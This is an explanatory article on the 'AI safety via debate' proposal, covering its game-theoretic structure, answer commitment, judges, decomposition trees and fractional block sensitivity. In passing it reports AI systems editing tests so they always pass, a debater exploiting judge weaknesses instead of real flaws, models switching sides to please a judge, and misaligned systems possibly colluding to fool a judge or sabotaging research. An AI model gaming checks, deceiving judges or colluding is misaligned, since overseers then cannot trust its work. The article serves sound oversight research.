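# AI Safety via Debate: How the Debate Game Is Built from Questions, Answers, Facts, Rules and a Judge

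## What a debate game is and why anyone would build one

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems answer the same question and then argue about their answers before a judge, usually a person, who decides which of them won. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, put the idea forward at the AI company OpenAI, and Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, rewrote it as a mathematical game whose parts one can vary separately. (Researchers also use the word "debate" for a technique in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps the two apart, since only the game described here has a judge.)

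### Answers that are too hard to judge

People can train an AI system by rewarding behaviour they approve of. They don't have to define a good film recommendation or a good simulated backflip, as long as they can recognise one. The method fails when they can't recognise good behaviour. For example, Kovařík and Carey note that nobody could have trained AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, by approving its moves one at a time, because some of them looked strange or wrong to human experts.

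Irving and colleagues sort tasks by whether a person can demonstrate them or judge the result. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper, and the system can learn by imitation. For other tasks, such as the backflip, the person can't demonstrate the task but can tell success from failure. For some tasks the person can do neither. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that went with the paper, gives the examples of an agent working in computer security and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

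Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. An AI agent carrying out a whole social science research project might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. This is bad science, but the finished paper could look fine. They note that AI systems already often cheat in slightly misconfigured training environments for programming, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass.

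One remedy is to have a second system point out flaws in the answer. But the criticism may be as hard to judge as the answer, and it may have flaws of its own that somebody has to point out, and so on. In the debate game, two systems keep attacking each other's statements until they reach one that the person can judge.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues describe the game in five steps.

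1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge also needs instructions in ordinary language, for example that the agent who said the most useful true thing wins. The arguing is mainly for training, so once training is over, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer.

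"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example question "Where should I go on vacation?" One agent, Alice, answers Alaska. That answer is hard to assess on its own, because there might be somewhere better. The other agent, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns.

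The judge's feeling of certainty is a bad reason to end the debate. After Bob's answer, the judge may have been sure that Bali was right because they had forgotten about the passport. After Alice's objection, they may have been just as sure of Alaska because they had never heard of the expedited service.

This exchange leaves out many possible arguments, such as Bali's beaches and the Alaskan summer. Nor does Alice switch to Hawaii, which should lose the debate because it would concede that Bali beat Alaska. The complete case for a destination is a tree of points and counterpoints, much too large to show anyone, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, and they compare this with Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move was good, but can watch two copies of the program play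 out the game from there and count the score.

The comparison makes debate look a little better than it is, since the rules of Go settle who won and no such rules exist for vacations. But the judge still has an easier job than the debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) describes that job as choosing between competing solutions instead of finding one. In the vacation example, a judge who can correctly rank any two destinations doesn't need arguments. If Alice names anything but the best place, Bob can name a better one and win, so Alice has to name the best.

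### The claim underneath

The method's usefulness depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They present it as an empirical claim that may hold in one setting and fail in another. If it holds, they hope that both agents will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods can find this way of playing, and that the resulting agents will be about as capable as agents without safety training.

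An example shows why this might hold. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph that the judge can't. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat and that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, has to explain the spot, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then be more green just above or below it, and Bob has to invent something again. Each lie has to fit both the facts around it and the earlier lies.

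There are also reasons to doubt the central claim. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so Alice might open with a falsehood that the judge likes and keep the judge's support throughout the debate. Another reason is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Li and colleagues trace to work by Barnes in 2020. A debater can use little computation to produce a dishonest argument that the opponent would need much more computation to refute. For example, if a very long argument contains a mistake, the opponent may be certain that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake. This is a direct counterexample to the central claim, at least for debaters with limited computing power. Li and colleagues avoid the problem for questions that split into sub-claims in a sufficiently stable way, but it remains open for other questions.

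In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute treats debate as one part of a solution to outer alignment, the problem of giving training a target that people actually want. The solution would also require guarantees about how thoroughly training explores, a way to handle obfuscated arguments, and good human input. The team argues that debate and these additions would together be enough. Experiments often test a more modest claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether, on questions with checkable answers, a debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than a single AI adviser or the answer alone.

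### The pieces

Every debate is about a question. Many questions have the form "what is the value of the function *f* in the actual world?", where *f* takes a complete description of the world and returns the answer. "How far is the Moon?" is one of these, and the vacation question can loosely be read as one too.

An answer is the claim a debater makes at the start and is scored on. Anything the debater says after that is an argument. "Bali" is an answer, while the remark about expedited passports is an argument. Only an answer can be the debate's result.

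Elementary facts are statements simple enough for the judge to check directly, such as how long the expedited service takes. Kovařík and Carey call them elementary features, and in their simplest model a world is just an infinite list of these features, each a number between 0 and 1.

Answering a question from facts requires a combination rule, which gives the answer once the answers to the question's parts are known. A trip to Bali is possible if the passport arrives in time *and* there is a seat on the plane, so the rule is "and". Li and colleagues call the rule an aggregator and give the example of majority vote, where you believe a claim if most published papers in the area support it. In the vacation debate, nobody states the rule, so the judge has to supply it.

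The protocol sets which arguments are legal, who speaks when, and when the debate ends. A computer can enforce parts of it. Kovařík and Carey observe that software can stop a debater from repeating a sentence word for word, but it takes a judge to notice when a debater rephrases an earlier point.

The judge, a person or a program, checks claims and turns the finished debate into a score. Kovařík and Carey find it useful to treat the judge as more like a collection of settings than a player, with no goals in the game. On this view, the same two debaters are playing a different game if the judge changes.

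Utilities are the numbers, between −1 and 1, that the debaters receive at the end of the debate. In Kovařík and Carey's simplest model, they depend on whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief.

### Enough game theory to follow the rest

In a zero-sum game the two utilities add up to zero, so Bob's utility is Alice's with the sign flipped. Debate needs this property. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* describes a debater who has spotted a flaw, but pointing it out would confuse the judge. The debater will point it out if a confused judge means a draw, but does better to keep quiet if it means that both sides lose.

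In the vacation debate, Alice has answered Alaska and Bob has answered Bali. If each then makes one argument, Alice first, the possible courses of the debate form a game tree with two branches for Alice, two for Bob after each of those, and four endings. Here is Alice's utility at each ending, with invented numbers.

| | Bob: expedited service takes two weeks | Bob: Bali has nicer beaches |
|---|---|---|
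| Alice: the passport won't arrive in time | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Alice: Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer | −0.6 | −0.7 |

The way to solve such a tree is to work backwards, or by "backward induction". As Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, explain it, one finds the best choice at each of the last moves, takes those choices as given, and then moves one step earlier. Bob moves last. If Alice has raised the passport, Bob mentions the expedited service, which leaves Alice with −0.4 instead of +0.8. If Alice has praised the summer, Bob brings up the beaches and Alice gets −0.7. Alice can foresee both replies, and −0.4 is better than −0.7, so Alice raises the passport. That is optimal play, and −0.4 is the value of the game: the utility the first player gets when both sides play optimally. (With these numbers the result is the same if Bob has to speak first. In general the order can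 matter.)

In Kovařík and Carey's definition, the debaters choose their answers simultaneously before the argument begins, so there is no last move to reason back from. But each debater can work out how the argument would end for any pair of answers and replace the whole argument with a single number. If the answers are the same, neither side gains anything. The second table shows these numbers, again as Alice's utility.

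| | Bob answers Alaska | Bob answers Bali |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers Alaska | 0 | −0.4 |
| Alice answers Bali | +0.4 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. If both answer Bali, a debater who switches to Alaska drops from 0 to −0.4, so this is an equilibrium. If one or both answer Alaska, a debater who answered Alaska can gain 0.4 by switching to Bali, so no other pair of answers is an equilibrium. The value of the answering game is 0, as it must be when the rules treat both players alike. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but each player's expected utility is the same in all of them, so the game has a single value.

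This calculation doesn't use the true answer. Suppose the passport office has no expedited appointments left before the traveller's departure. Then Alaska is the right answer, but both debaters still say Bali, because Alice has no turn left to mention the appointments. Now suppose we change only the length of the debate, so that each side makes two arguments, and the best Bob can do is hold Alice to +0.6, whoever speaks first. The entries −0.4 and +0.4 in the second table become +0.6 and −0.6, and both debaters answer Alaska at the new equilibrium.

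### What the world fixes and what the designer chooses

Kovařík and Carey's full definition combines the two phases. The game starts with a world drawn at random from a known distribution, and both debaters see that world and the question. They choose their answers (the answering phase) and then alternate arguments until the protocol ends the debate (the arguing phase). The judge then makes one check on the world, which Kovařík and Carey call an experiment. The dialogue and the result of the check determine each debater's utility. The outcome is the answer of the debater with the higher utility, or a random choice between the two answers if they tie. The debate error is the distance between that outcome and the truth. Bob answered the vacation question after Alice did, which the definition allows as a variant.

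Kovařík and Carey separate what a designer can change from what the designer generally has to accept, which they call the environment. The environment contains the possible worlds and their probabilities, all the possible questions and answers, how far each answer is from the truth, and the checks a judge could make. The designer picks one question, the answers to allow, the language the debaters use, the protocol with its stopping rule, the check that follows a given dialogue, and the utilities.

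The designer only partly controls the combination rule. By choosing a question, the designer also chooses the function *f*, but doesn't decide how the true value of *f* depends on the facts. In Li and colleagues' protocol, all parties agree on a combination rule before the debate starts, and one debater then proposes how to split the claim into parts.

The designer also controls only part of the judge's role. A designer can recruit a better judge or write better instructions, which changes how the judge scores a dialogue and which check the judge makes, but not which checks are possible. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case of a debate over whether a coin landed heads, in which nobody ever reveals the coin, so the judge can't check the answer.

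## Questions and answers: what each side commits to

In Kovařík and Carey's definition of the game, five pieces fix what counts as an answer and how wrong each answer is:

- The set of possible worlds, *W*, with *w* for a single world.
- The prior, π, which gives the worlds their probabilities.
- The question, *q*. Formally this is only a string of text, but usually it asks for the value of a function *f*.
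- The answer space, *A*, which contains everything a debater may answer.
- The deviation, τ(*q*, *a*, *w*), a number from 0 upwards that measures how far the answer *a* is from the truth in world *w*. For a numerical question it can simply be the distance |*f*(*w*) − *a*|.

### Three questions

Suppose the vacation debate has narrowed to the yes/no question of whether the traveller can get to Bali in time. Suppose also that the answer depends on only two independent facts: whether the passport office has an expedited appointment left (probability 0.7) and whether the plane has a seat left (probability 0.8). There are then four possible worlds.

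| Appointment left? | Seat left? | Probability | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.56 | yes (1) |
| yes | no | 0.14 | no (0) |
| no | yes | 0.24 | no (0) |
| no | no | 0.06 | no (0) |

A wrong answer has deviation 1. Someone who knows only the prior and always says yes has an average deviation of 0.44. Hedging by always answering 0.56, if the rules allow it, is worse, with an average deviation of 0.49. The debaters can do better because they see the actual world, and the debate has to make them give the answer they know.

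"How far is the Moon?" is a numerical question. If we allow answers from 0 to 1,000,000 km and rescale them to between 0 and 1, the true average distance of 384,400 km becomes 0.3844. A debater who answers 400,000 km has a deviation of 0.0156. Kovařík and Carey mostly work with answers between 0 and 1. This loses little generality, because a question whose answer is several numbers can be split into one debate per number.

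"Which restaurant should I go to?" is a question about preferences. The deviation could be how dissatisfied the person would be at each restaurant. But some of the relevant facts are in the person's head, so the debaters may see only part of the world, which Kovařík and Carey allow as an extension. There might also be no fact of the matter. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) spells out the usual assumption, which is that our true preferences are a function that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. (In that paper's notation, the input to *f* is the question and not the world.)

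If the assumption fails, the deviation fails too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They could measure which debater won, but not how often the judge was right.

Factual questions can have this problem too. At OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates between people, described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. They used physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. While constructing the dishonest side's arguments, they realised that several promising questions were underspecified and that a different answer was quite reasonable.

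### Choosing an answer and arguing for it

When the question is where to travel, choosing an answer requires knowledge of destinations, and defending it also requires knowing what will convince the judge. Different systems could do the two jobs. A debate can go wrong because one side argued badly for the right answer, or because both sides chose the answers they expected to be easiest to convince the judge of. Separating choice from defense helps to tell which happened.

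Carro and colleagues studied the choice of side separately. They asked each of four language models every question five times to establish its view, and kept only the questions where every model's view stayed the same when the question was rephrased. Then they described a judge with the opposite view and asked the model which side it would prefer to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when no judge was described. We can't tell whether switching was a good strategy, because the judge in the actual debates didn't play the character described. In those debates, the models were more persuasive when they defended their original view.

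In the code and logic tasks of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model criticises another's solution. Most of the improvement in the verdicts came from the critic's opening stance, and rebuttals made the verdicts neither better nor worse.

### Answering together or in turn

Whether the debaters answer simultaneously or in turn matters only if good arguments can make the judge's preferences circular. Suppose that, after the best arguments on both sides, Bali beats Alaska, Alaska beats Crete and Crete beats Bali, each time by 0.4. If Bob answers second, he can always pick the destination that beats the first answer and get +0.4, whichever destination is actually best. If both debaters answer simultaneously, the equilibrium is for each to pick at random with probability 1/3 per destination, and the value of the game is 0. This is fair to the debaters, but the best destination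 wins only a third of the time.

### Why an answer has to stay put

Alice is not allowed to switch her answer from Alaska to Hawaii after hearing Bob's case for Bali. If she were, Bob would have to refute Alaska, then Hawaii, then whatever she thought of next, and a short debate wouldn't be enough.

Irving and colleagues tested this with a game in which two agents argue about which digit a picture shows and reveal a few of its pixels to the judge. If the lying agent doesn't have to name a digit, it wins when the judge ends up believing any wrong digit, so it can aim for whichever one fits the pixels already revealed. Once it has named a digit, such as 8, it has to make that digit look more likely than the true one. The liar won much less often when it had to commit in advance.

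Under this rule, an honest debater who notices a mistake can't correct it. That would be strange in a human conversation, where people hope to learn from each other. Irving and colleagues accept it because they are interested in the end of training, when they assume both agents use the best available arguments. They also consider a variant with a new pair of agents at each step, so that no agent has a reason to defend an earlier agent's mistake. The judge would then have to score each step separately, which may be much harder than picking the winner of a whole debate.

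A debater can also keep its wording and change its meaning. In one of Barnes and colleagues' debates, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and so the water spills over. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but the displacement of ice and air together doesn't, and the argument works only if the total increases. Whichever step the opponent challenged, the debater could claim to have meant whatever made that step true. So debaters need ways to hold each other to one meaning in their arguments as well as in their answers.

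### Who argues for which answer

Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers freely, even the same one, so that "no one is forced to lie". The designer doesn't need to know the truth to assign roles, and doesn't reward anyone specifically for fooling the judge. But debaters who choose freely may pick the answer they think will convince the judge, as the models in Carro and colleagues' experiment seem to have tried to do. Agreement can also mislead, because the judge learns only that neither side expected to win with a different answer, and two copies of the same model may share a blind spot.

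In experiments, researchers usually assign one debater to be honest and the other to lie. Irving and colleagues did this in the digit game, and they recommend it for human debaters, who might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit. If the honest side beats every possible liar, a debater who is free to choose would also do best to be honest. Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge that exactly one side is honest. This makes judging easier, because the judge can accept anything both sides agree on, and a single exposed lie decides the debate. The assumption may be false, but this doesn't affect optimal play as long as honesty beats each dishonest strategy more than half the time. It might affect training, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a dishonest debater no reason to become slightly less dishonest.

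Outside experiments, nobody knows which debater to call the honest one. A designer could assign opposite answers without knowing which is right, but if one of them is right, the other debater practises defending a falsehood. A debater with the wrong answer is not necessarily lying. Carro and colleagues point out that it may believe the answer, and could then argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the truth.

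Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried something in between. One debater argued for the answer the model would have given if simply asked, and its opponent argued for the other. The first debater was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so its opponent had to defend a wrong answer just as often. The researchers left a fully free choice of answers to future work, and warned that their models had already been trained to be honest, which may handicap the side that has to lie.

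*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) drops fixed positions. The models work out their disagreement together, and the judge checks only what they agree on. But this removes the opponent who has a reason to expose a lie, and the paper tests the method only on competent models that aren't fundamentally dishonest.

In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution without offering an answer of his own. A weaker model then judges whether Alice's final answer is right. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training a model on another model's verdicts, and reward hacking here means learning to fool the judge.) Alice and Bob are in effect debating the yes/no question "Is Alice's answer correct?", with Alice committed to yes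 and Bob to no.

In one version, Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but he still earned more whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. He often conceded early in training and rarely did so later. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because they keep only Alice's first answer after training and want it to survive the strongest possible attack. They compare Bob to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who may lie.

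Bob may attack the judge's weaknesses instead of Alice's mistakes. He did this when his criticism had no length limit, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers limited him to 150 words, which may also stop him from explaining a subtle error. Because a single model plays both parts, it learns to solve problems as Alice and, as Bob, to say whatever sways the judge.

### "This cannot be settled here"

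Some questions are too hard for the debaters, or would take longer to settle than the debate allows. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits this, but only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without this condition, debaters could safely claim ignorance on every question.

In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob could refute her by naming an advantage of Bali so large that no advantage of Alaska could offset it or even make the comparison difficult.

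Irving and colleagues also give an example where the debaters can test the claim directly. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game with best play, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice says the game will go on too long to tell, so they play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question was answerable; otherwise, Alice was right. She can't prove her claim just by pointing out that some very long games exist, because Bob may be able to avoid them.

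This makes "cannot be settled here" an unusual answer, because its truth depends on the length of the debate as well as on the world. It also differs from answering 0.5 to a question about a probability, which is a definite claim and may be wrong. The designer would notice if debaters answered "cannot be settled here" so often that debate became useless. It is harder to notice when they should have given that answer and didn't, if the opponent can't win by pointing that out.

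### Answers too long to read

The best answer may be a long document. Irving and colleagues give the example of a request for a 100-page summary of how effective quantitative easing is. Each debater still commits to a complete answer at the start, but the judge doesn't read all of it. During the debate, either side can reveal small parts of either document. So Alice can show the judge a misleading paragraph on page 70 of Bob's summary, and Bob can't rewrite it. If following Bob's answer would be harmful, she can warn the judge while most of it remains hidden. This works only if the extracts are guaranteed to be genuine.

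In a long series of actions, such as a robot's movements, each action gets its own debate because the system can compute it only after taking the previous one.

### Three uses of the same game

We can use debate to check an existing answer from any source. Either one debater argues that the answer is correct and the other that it is wrong, or we debate it against a series of rival answers and discard it if it loses to any of them. The answer being tested does not go through an answering phase. Li and colleagues give the example of a finished research paper, which Alice defends while Bob looks for flaws.

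Debate can also produce a training signal. The system debates many questions, and each verdict slightly changes how it will answer in future. In the safety case from the AI Security Institute (AISI), debate trains an AI research agent not to sabotage its work, for example by producing false results. This training continues while the agent is in use. An occasional wrong verdict does limited harm, but a judge who makes the same mistake every time teaches the system to exploit that mistake.

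The game can also give a capable AI a reason to answer a single question well. Barnes and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist. If you pay by how good the answers look to a layperson, you will get lazy and incorrect ones. But if two experts know that they will have to debate their answers and that only the winner gets paid, both should give good answers from the start, as long as debate favours the truth. You could then use either answer before hearing the verdict. This works only if the AI systems care about the reward and compete for it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned systems could easily collude to fool the judge, so they would train models through debate first and only then use debates to catch bad behaviour.

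## Elementary facts and the rule that combines them

In feature debate, Kovařík and Carey's simplest model, the debaters can argue only by stating elementary facts. If we number the facts of a world *w* as *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, every argument has the form "fact number *i* has the value *x*". The model comes from the digit game, where each fact is a pixel and the function *f* turns all the pixels into a digit.

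The judge can check only one fact per debate, but this is enough to stop debaters from lying about facts, because the opponent can point out a lie and the judge can check and penalise it. Kovařík and Carey therefore leave false statements of fact out of the model. Debaters can still mislead the judge by choosing which facts to mention.

Some facts contain too much information to reveal in one argument. An argument might reveal which city someone lives in, for example, but not the full address. Kovařík and Carey model this by writing each fact in binary and letting an argument reveal one digit. The number 0.75 is 0.11 in binary, and from the first digit after the point the judge learns only that the value is at least 0.5.

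### Four rules for the same facts

Suppose five facts matter for the trip to Bali: the passport will arrive in time, the plane has a seat left, the hotel has a room, a friend can come along, and the weather will be dry. Each is 1 if true and 0 if false. If all are true except the last, whether the answer is yes or no still depends on the rule that combines them.

| Rule | Question | Calculation | Answer |
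|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold (AND) | Will everything go as planned? | one fact is false | no |
| Majority | Will most things go as planned? | 4 of 5 are true | yes |
| Odd number (parity) | Will an odd number of things go as planned? | 4 is even | no |
| Weighted sum | Is the trip worth it? (weights 4, 2, 2, 1, 1; yes if the sum is above 5) | 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 | yes |

If the rule is AND, a single false fact makes the answer no, but the answer is yes only if every fact is true. Kovařík and Carey call questions of this type unfair because a debater who truthfully argues for yes has to reveal all the relevant facts, while the opponent only has to avoid helping, for example by talking about something else.

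Parity is an unrealistic rule for choosing a vacation, but it describes a hallway lamp with several switches, where flipping any switch changes the lamp whatever the positions of the others. Under this rule, a judge who thinks each fact is equally likely to be true or false is still at 50% after learning four of the five facts. A judge who expects most facts to be false does no better. After each argument they are confident that no more true facts are coming, so each new true fact reverses their opinion.

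A weighted sum is the natural rule for combining pros and cons. Kovařík and Carey derive one from probability theory for facts that are independent evidence about the answer. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a hotel is good. One guest praises it, which is four times as likely for a good hotel as for a bad one. Another complains, which is twice as likely for a bad hotel as for a good one. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 and then to 2:1, a probability of 67%. The base-2 logarithm of the final odds is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. Each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, regardless of the order in which the debaters mention them.

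This works only if the guests formed their opinions separately. If the second guest copied the first one's review, the sum would include the same evidence twice. Kovařík and Carey think independence is often a reasonable approximation, for example when choosing a car, and an especially good one for questionnaires filled in by unconnected people.

### From a single rule to a tree

Most debates don't start with elementary facts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. Alice submits a large change to some software, and Bob claims that one function in it returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step. Bob disputes one step, where the function calls a library (code that somebody else wrote). Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a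 different version. The judge can now look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

Only the version number is an elementary fact here, so feature debate can't represent the earlier exchanges. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are probably critical for debate to work. They suggest modelling the claims with a Bayesian network, a diagram of claims with probabilities that describe how each depends on others, but note that such networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation to use.

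Li and colleagues use a simpler structure, in which every question has a yes/no answer. Their one-step combination rule takes three inputs:

- a claim *x*,
- a list of *q* sub-claims *y*₁, ..., *y*_q, and
- an answer *z*₁, ..., *z*_q to each sub-claim, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

The number *q* is the width of the rule. The rule either rejects the split of *x* into these sub-claims or returns 1 or 0 as the answer to *x*. If it accepts the split and all *q* answers are correct, it must return the correct answer to *x*.

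Applying the rule repeatedly produces a decomposition tree with the original question at the top. Each claim above the bottom level has *q* sub-claims below it, and the rule turns their correct answers into the correct answer to the claim. After *d* levels of splits, the tree has *q*^*d* claims at the bottom, each of which the judge can settle with a single judgment. With 99 sub-claims per split and three levels, there are 970,299 such claims.

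The facts at the bottom of this tree differ slightly from Kovařík and Carey's. In feature debate, a fact is part of the world, and the judge looks it up. In Li and colleagues' model, human judgment defines the correct answer at the bottom of the tree, so if people are consistently wrong about one of these claims, their mistake counts as the truth in the model.

### Who proposes the parts and who vouches for the rule

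Li and colleagues fix the combination rule before the debate, but the tree grows as a debater proposes sub-claims. The rule depends on the claims as well as the answers, so it can use AND for one claim and majority for another. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) fix more in advance in *How to Avoid Debate*, starting from an explicit description of the whole computation. They study how a single AI system can prove an answer to a checker without an opponent.

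In Barnes and colleagues' debates between people, each argument consisted of two to four claims, with no agreed rule for combining them. The opponent could object to any one of the claims or to the structure of the argument.

The paper's example about prime numbers shows why both objections are necessary. The dishonest debater says that there are 5 primes up to 10, when there are only 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7). The supporting sub-claim is that there are 2 primes between 5 and 10, which added to the 3 primes up to 5 makes 5. If "between" excludes 5, the sub-claim is false, because only 7 is left. If "between" includes 5, the sub-claim is true, but the sum counts the number 5 twice, so the honest debater has to attack the addition.

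Checking the facts isn't enough. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often split a problem in the wrong way and then said only true things about the parts. Honest debaters also seemed to do worse when they could only attack this split and not present an argument of their own, so the researchers had both sides argue for their own answers.

Li and colleagues require that a person can easily verify that the rule always turns correct answers to the parts into the correct answer to the whole. This is a strong requirement, and their example of a majority vote over published papers may not meet it. Each sub-claim in that example is that one paper is correct and supports the conclusion. If journals in the field rarely publish negative results, every sub-claim could be true and the conclusion still false. An opponent who can only challenge sub-claims would then have no false one to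 challenge.

A split can also be valid without the judge being able to see that it is. Suppose the question is whether 5,382 is divisible by 3, and Alice replaces it with the question of whether the sum of its digits, 18, is divisible by 3. This split is valid, but a judge who has never heard of the digit-sum test has no reason to accept it. Li and colleagues allow the rule to reject such splits, in which case the debater who proposed the split immediately loses. They consider this acceptable as long as the rule accepts most splits that are obviously valid, since a clever debater will avoid the others.

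Alice could use long division instead. Or she could address the judge's doubt by claiming both that the digit-sum test is valid and that 18 is divisible by 3. The judge can then see that the conclusion follows, and Bob can dispute the test itself. But Alice's argument now depends on one more sub-claim being true.

### How well a lie can hide

If Alice supports a false answer with sub-claims that imply it, at least one of those sub-claims is false. If Bob can examine only one, his chance of picking a false one depends on the rule and on what Alice has said about the parts.

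Li and colleagues measure it with fractional block sensitivity, a concept from the study of how much of a function's input one must read to know its output. A block is a set of sub-claims. It is sensitive if switching every answer in it, from true to false or the reverse, changes the overall result. Whenever Alice's overall answer is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block.

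The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the solution to a linear program, a problem where you make a sum as large or as small as possible under constraints that are also sums:

- Give each sensitive block *B* a weight λ(*B*) of at least 0. For each sub-claim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The largest possible total of the λ(*B*) is ρ.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here the two have the same solution:

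- Give each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*(*i*) of at least 0. Within each sensitive block, the weights must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total of the *t*(*i*) is also ρ.

These programs describe the two sides of a game of hide-and-seek. Alice chooses a sensitive block to lie about, and Bob chooses one sub-claim to examine. He gets 1 from Alice if it is in her block and 0 if it isn't. If Bob chooses each sub-claim *i* with probability proportional to *t*(*i*), he finds a lie with probability at least 1/ρ, whichever block Alice chose. If Alice chooses each block *B* with probability proportional to λ(*B*), each sub-claim is false with probability at most 1/ρ, so Bob can't do better and the value of the game to him is 1/ρ.

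Now take 99 papers and the majority rule, which requires 50 supporting papers. Suppose Alice says that 66 papers support her claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 must be false. Bob gives each of these 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other papers 0. Every sensitive block then has a total weight of at least 1, and the sum over all papers is 66/17, or about 3.9. Alice can't hide better than by lying about 17 of the 66 at random. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he finds a false one at least 26% of the time. (Li and colleagues work with fractions instead of whole papers and get exactly 4 and 25%.)

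If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her claim, she loses the majority if just one of those 50 doesn't. Bob has to give each of the 50 papers a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50, and his chance of finding a false one by checking a single paper may be only 2%. If she says that all 99 support it, 50 must be false before she loses the majority, and the sensitivity is 99/50, or about 2. The rule and the number of papers are the same in both cases, so the sensitivity depends partly on how close the vote is.

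If the rule is AND and Alice says all *n* sub-claims are true, changing any one of them to false would change the answer, so the sensitivity is *n*. For 99 papers, the sensitivity is 99.

The five facts about Bali show how the four rules differ. Alice either says all five are true or admits that the weather won't be dry.

| Rule | Sensitivity if Alice says all five are true | Sensitivity if she admits the weather won't be dry |
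|---|---|---|
| AND | 5 | 1 |
| Majority | 5/3 | 2 |
| Parity | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 2 |

With AND, Alice's overall answer becomes no if she admits that one fact is false. If that fact is "the weather is dry", her answer can be wrong only if the weather is dry after all, so Bob knows to check the weather. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity whatever Alice says, because changing any single fact reverses the result.

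The weighted sum shows why Bob shouldn't always pick at random with equal probabilities. Suppose Alice has admitted that the weather won't be dry, which leaves a total of 9. Her yes is wrong if the passport won't arrive (9 − 4 = 5, which isn't above 5), or if there is neither a seat nor a room. Bob can examine the passport half the time and the seat the other half, without ever asking about the friend. Any lie big enough to change the answer must involve the passport or the seat, so he examines part of it with probability at least 1/2.

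Sensitivities multiply across the levels of a tree, so three levels of splits, each with a sensitivity of 66/17, have a total sensitivity of about 59, although there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. This assumes that the bottom claims are all different. If Alice lists the same claim 99 times under an AND, there is only one claim to check.

Li and colleagues use the measure in a protocol where Alice loses if the sensitivity of her split exceeds a limit.

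### Arguments that are correct but fragile

A limit on sensitivity excludes some correct arguments. It could exclude Alice's argument even if exactly 50 papers really do support her claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss in their protocol, which uses an equivalent condition they call stability. They argue that the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this form from false ones, so the safe choice is to reject both. Alice needs only one stable way to split the question, and training should teach her to use it, but for some questions she may be able to find only unstable ones.

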